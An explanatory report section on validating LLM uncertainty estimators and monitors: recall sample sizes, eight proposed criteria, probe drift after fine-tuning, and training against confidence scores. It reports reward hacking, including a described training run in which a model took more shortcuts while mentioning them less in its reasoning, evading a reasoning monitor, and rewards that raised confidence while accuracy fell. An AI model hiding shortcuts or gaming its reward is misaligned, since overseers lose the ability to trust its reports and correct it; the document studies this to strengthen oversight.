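A flag that is right 14% of the time can still help reviewers. If the hospital's chatbot gets 20 of its 1,000 answers wrong, the estimator flags 114 answers, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Staff who read 114 answers at random would find about two errors. But if the software blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold 98 good answers to stop 16 bad ones. At this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.6% for half the flags to be right.

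Attacks on a chatbot are probably much rarer than factual errors. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. When choosing thresholds, the researchers therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

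### How many known errors a recall claim needs

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that its estimator catches more than 90% of wrong answers. If the true recall were exactly 90%, the chance of catching all of n independent errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. The hospital therefore needs to test the estimator on at least 29 known errors, and catch them all, to show recall above 90% with 95% confidence. If the estimator misses any, the hospital needs a larger sample.

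| Known errors missed | Known errors needed | Outputs to grade if 50% are wrong | Outputs to grade if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 58 | 1,450 |
| 1 | 46 | 92 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 61 | 122 | 3,050 |

The last two columns are averages for a random sample. Grading only the flagged outputs would save work, but it can't measure recall because the missed errors are among the outputs the estimator did not flag. Planting errors would also save work, but the result would apply to planted errors, which models in the image-caption test described earlier found much more easily than natural ones.

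An estimator with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing a test that requires it to catch all 29 known errors, so a developer who expects that level of performance should plan for a larger sample. Showing recall above 99% takes at least 299 known errors. Errors from the same passage also provide less evidence than independent ones, because an estimator that catches one will probably catch the others.

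### Eight criteria

The criteria below are a proposal, not an established standard. Each comes with a case that shows why it matters.

1. The label in the controlled task measures what oversight needs. Probes that separated true from false statements with AUROCs above 0.95 scored about 0.55 on replies in which a model gave in to a user's wrong answer.
2. The assumption that makes the method work holds in the target text. Semantic entropy treats varied answers as a sign of ignorance, which can be wrong when a question has several right answers.
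3. Tests show transfer across several unlike domains. Models that learned to predict their accuracy on arithmetic mostly tracked their output consistency on other subjects.
4. The unit that the estimator scores is the unit that people or software act on. Token probabilities ranked the lines of a long answer better than the single items in it, so they are a weak basis for correcting one number.
5. The developer has reset the threshold on labelled target examples. Thresholds for P(True) set on school maths missed their recall targets on trivia by more than 25 percentage points on average.
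6. The method beats answer length and output consistency. The activation measure eRank, whose scores closely followed answer length, fell from first to fourth of six methods when a language model replaced word overlap as the grader.
7. People have audited the grades on the target text. The same change of grader cut perplexity's AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.584.
8. The developer retests the method when the model changes or when training uses the score. Fine-tuning a model reduced the AUROC of existing probes by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases in a 2026 test described below.

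The table shows which criteria each use requires.

| Criterion | Sorting | Blocking or escalating | Training reward | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label measures what oversight needs | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Assumption holds in target text | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Transfer across unlike domains | Required if nobody has graded target text | Required if requests vary | Required | Required |
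| Unit scored is unit acted on | Helpful | Required | Required | Required |
| Threshold reset on target examples | Not needed | Required | Only if the reward uses a threshold | Required |
| Beats length and consistency | Helpful | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Audited target grades | Helpful | Required | Required | Required |
| Retest | After fine-tuning | After any change of model or settings | During training | After any change of model or settings |

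Sorting outputs for human review requires the least validation, because the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm or find the error in a long flagged passage. Showing that an estimator predicts errors better than answer length does matters most when it is used as a training reward, since a model can easily learn to write shorter or longer answers. For a safety claim, it also matters that the estimator outperforms a measure of consistency across repeated answers, because an estimator that only tracks consistency misses errors the model makes every time.

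Controlled tasks can show whether a method beats length and consistency baselines and can expose a false assumption, but they can't supply a threshold or audited grades for a different kind of text. Validation on controlled tasks alone is therefore enough for blocking, rewards and safety claims only when the target is the same kind of controlled task, such as new sums given to the same model.

Validation on controlled tasks can be enough to sort outputs for review when the assumption plausibly holds in the target text and the method has worked in several different domains. If the ranking is useless, reviewers do no worse than if they had picked outputs at random. They do worse only if the ranking is reversed, as happened in the tests on AI agents, where one way of combining token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.23 (0.5 is chance).

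### After the model changes

Companies often update a model after training probes on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. None were meant to detect factual errors, so the exact rates in the study may not carry over to uncertainty estimation.

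| Kind of update | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Cases where AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the model at lower precision) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights | 43% | 14% |
| The same fine-tuning on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. A nearly unchanged AUROC is therefore not enough evidence that an automatic block with a strict threshold still works.

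New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the models still represented the same information in a slightly different direction. In a smaller test, Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A developer would still need labels to confirm that the repair had worked on a new model.

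Changes in how the software runs a model seem to matter less for probes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran 768 probes under different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision and found that their ranking stayed intact. But two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the difference in accuracy implied, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If 30 verdicts switch from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, the number of correct verdicts falls by only five, although 55 users may get a different result. Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests of temperature and precision showed that methods based on the model's output probabilities can be more sensitive to settings.

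### Training against the score

A developer who rewards a model for low uncertainty gives it two ways to earn the reward. It can become more accurate, or it can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and training rewards whichever answer the model gives more often. If this continues until the model always gives the same answer, the results are as follows:

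| | Right answers before | Right answers after | Semantic entropy before | Semantic entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 60% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Question B | 40% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |

Average accuracy is still 50%, but the model now answers question B wrong every time, and the entropy that indicated possible errors on both questions is gone.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards of this kind, including token entropy, the probability of the whole reply and agreement between samples. They prove that such rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which helps when the model's initial confidence matches its accuracy and hurts when it doesn't. In their experiments, performance rose and then collapsed with every method, and the timing depended more on the initial model than on engineering choices. Training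 on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse.

A measure of confidence can also rise while the model gets worse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, rose steeply during training as performance on programming problems declined. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

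The design of the reward can still affect whether training collapses. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that training collapsed when it optimised self-certainty directly, but was stable when it used self-certainty only to weight answers relative to each other. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this stability may not last with longer training. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse onto the initial majority answer, but only if the developer adds it before the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

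Probes may be harder to exploit than the model's own confidence, because a developer can run them on a copy of the model that training doesn't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3 12B and prompts that ask for long factual answers:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro searches the web to label the factual claims in Gemma's answers. One probe learns to find the claims, and another learns to predict which are false.
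2. When a claim looks false, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. Two other probes score the retraction or correction, using activations from the original, frozen Gemma.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma to write retractions and corrections that score well. The reward also depends on whether the response is readable and on topic.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from changes in the model's ordinary answers. Inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing made it more careful in the rest of the answer, which accounted for 35 points, and fixing the claims themselves accounted for 13. Scoring the responses with probes cost about $3,800 in computation, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

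Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. The model made about as many claims per answer as it had before training, and the reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read activations from the frozen model or the trained one. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result. Gemini also graded both the probes' training data and the final answers, so the evaluation could miss false claims that Gemini tends to grade as true.

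The same experiment shows that validation can overstate how well a probe works in use. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples, where Gemini had marked the start and end of each claim. In use, another probe had to find the claims, and the activations came from the trained model. At a threshold of 0.7, which the researchers had not tuned for this setting, 85% of the flagged claims were false, but the system flagged only 56% of all false claims. The reward did not come from this probe, so the low recall is not evidence that the model had learned to evade it.

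*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a frozen classifier of internal features, here to penalize answers that look unsupported. It combines the penalty with a reward for overlap with a reference answer. This reward limits how far the model can drift towards answers that only satisfy the classifier, but it requires questions with known answers.

Training can affect the signal that a monitor relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%.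 The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

A monitor that counted those words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Although written reasoning is not an uncertainty estimator, training can change stated confidence too. A developer who trains against any score should therefore keep a second measure out of training, such as human grades on a random sample, and check that the two still agree.

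### How people read confidence scores

Some systems show the score to users and let them decide what to do. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI tools, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

The people interviewed wanted chatbots to state their confidence but disagreed about what the stated confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. An estimator can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a user who reads "85%" as the accurate share of a long reply.

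In the experiment, each person saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
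| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

Confidence indicators changed people's judgments about as much as the correctness of the answer did, and neither changed them much. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points for wrong answers and rose by 0.45 for right ones. It fell slightly further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

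Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, since users object more to a confident error than to an unsure right answer. The study can't show whether people would learn to use a well-calibrated score, because each participant saw only one answer and the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness. It does show that developers can't assume users will act on a percentage as intended. A label such as "about 15 in 100 answers with this score are wrong" would at least make clear what the number measures, but it would also need testing with users.

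### When no labelled examples exist

One objection to these criteria is that people most want an estimator when they have no labelled examples of the target text. If they could grade the outputs, they might not need the estimator.

In many cases, though, an organization can afford to grade a sample of outputs but not all of them. If the hospital's staff graded 50 random answers a day and 2% were wrong, they would collect 29 known errors in about a month. They could use the estimator to sort answers in the meantime, then reset its threshold using those errors before using it to block answers. The sample has to be random because grading only the answers the estimator ranks as most doubtful would reveal few of the errors it misses.

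Theory also suggests that labelled errors are hard to replace. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model the facts as an unknown set of true statements. A detector is given more and more of these statements and must eventually determine whether a language model produces anything outside the set. The researchers prove that this is as hard as identifying the set, which is impossible for most collections of possible sets. One reason is that a statement missing from the examples may be false, or true but not yet shown. If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable collection.

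These results concern an idealized detector with unlimited time and examples. In the version where detection is possible, the detector eventually receives a label for every statement in the domain, so the proof doesn't show how many labels are enough or whether labels from trivia would help detect errors in medical advice. The proof supports collecting labelled errors but doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on one kind of error will work on another.

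Several methods can partly replace target labels. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines a small labelled set with a large number of ungraded outputs, which it treats as an unknown mixture of true and false. Labels on another model's replies can also help, since the probes that Obeso and colleagues tested transferred better between models than from trivia to long text. If only the model has changed, Duan's realignment may repair a probe without new labels.

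Testing a method in many domains gives some idea of how it will do in a new one. Suppose a developer has tested an estimator in nine domains and picks a tenth at random from the same pool. The tenth has a 10% chance of giving the worst result of the ten, so the lowest of the nine AUROCs is a reasonable cautious forecast. But a domain without labels is seldom a random pick. It may lack labels because it is too difficult for people to grade, and that difficulty could also make the estimator fail. The developer also needs a threshold for the estimator's scores, which an AUROC forecast does not provide.

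Controlled tasks can also rule out methods. If a method treats additional right answers as errors on a controlled test, it will probably do the same when users ask questions with several right answers. A controlled test can show that a score gets less calibrated as answers get longer, or that it can't separate repeated errors from facts. Such a failure counts against the method when its cause is also present in the target text.

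A poor result is weaker grounds for rejecting a method when the cause is unknown. Stated confidence did poorly on arithmetic word problems but came first on biographies, so a developer who required good results on arithmetic would have discarded it. Approving a bad method is usually more dangerous than rejecting a useful one, because it may lead people to remove existing safeguards.

On some tasks, such as producing novel research, even experts may be unable to tell whether a model's output is right. Controlled tests can still rule out methods with known faults for these tasks, but they can't show what share of errors the remaining methods would catch. Those methods could therefore help people decide which outputs to examine first, but they couldn't support a claim that the outputs are safe to use unchecked.
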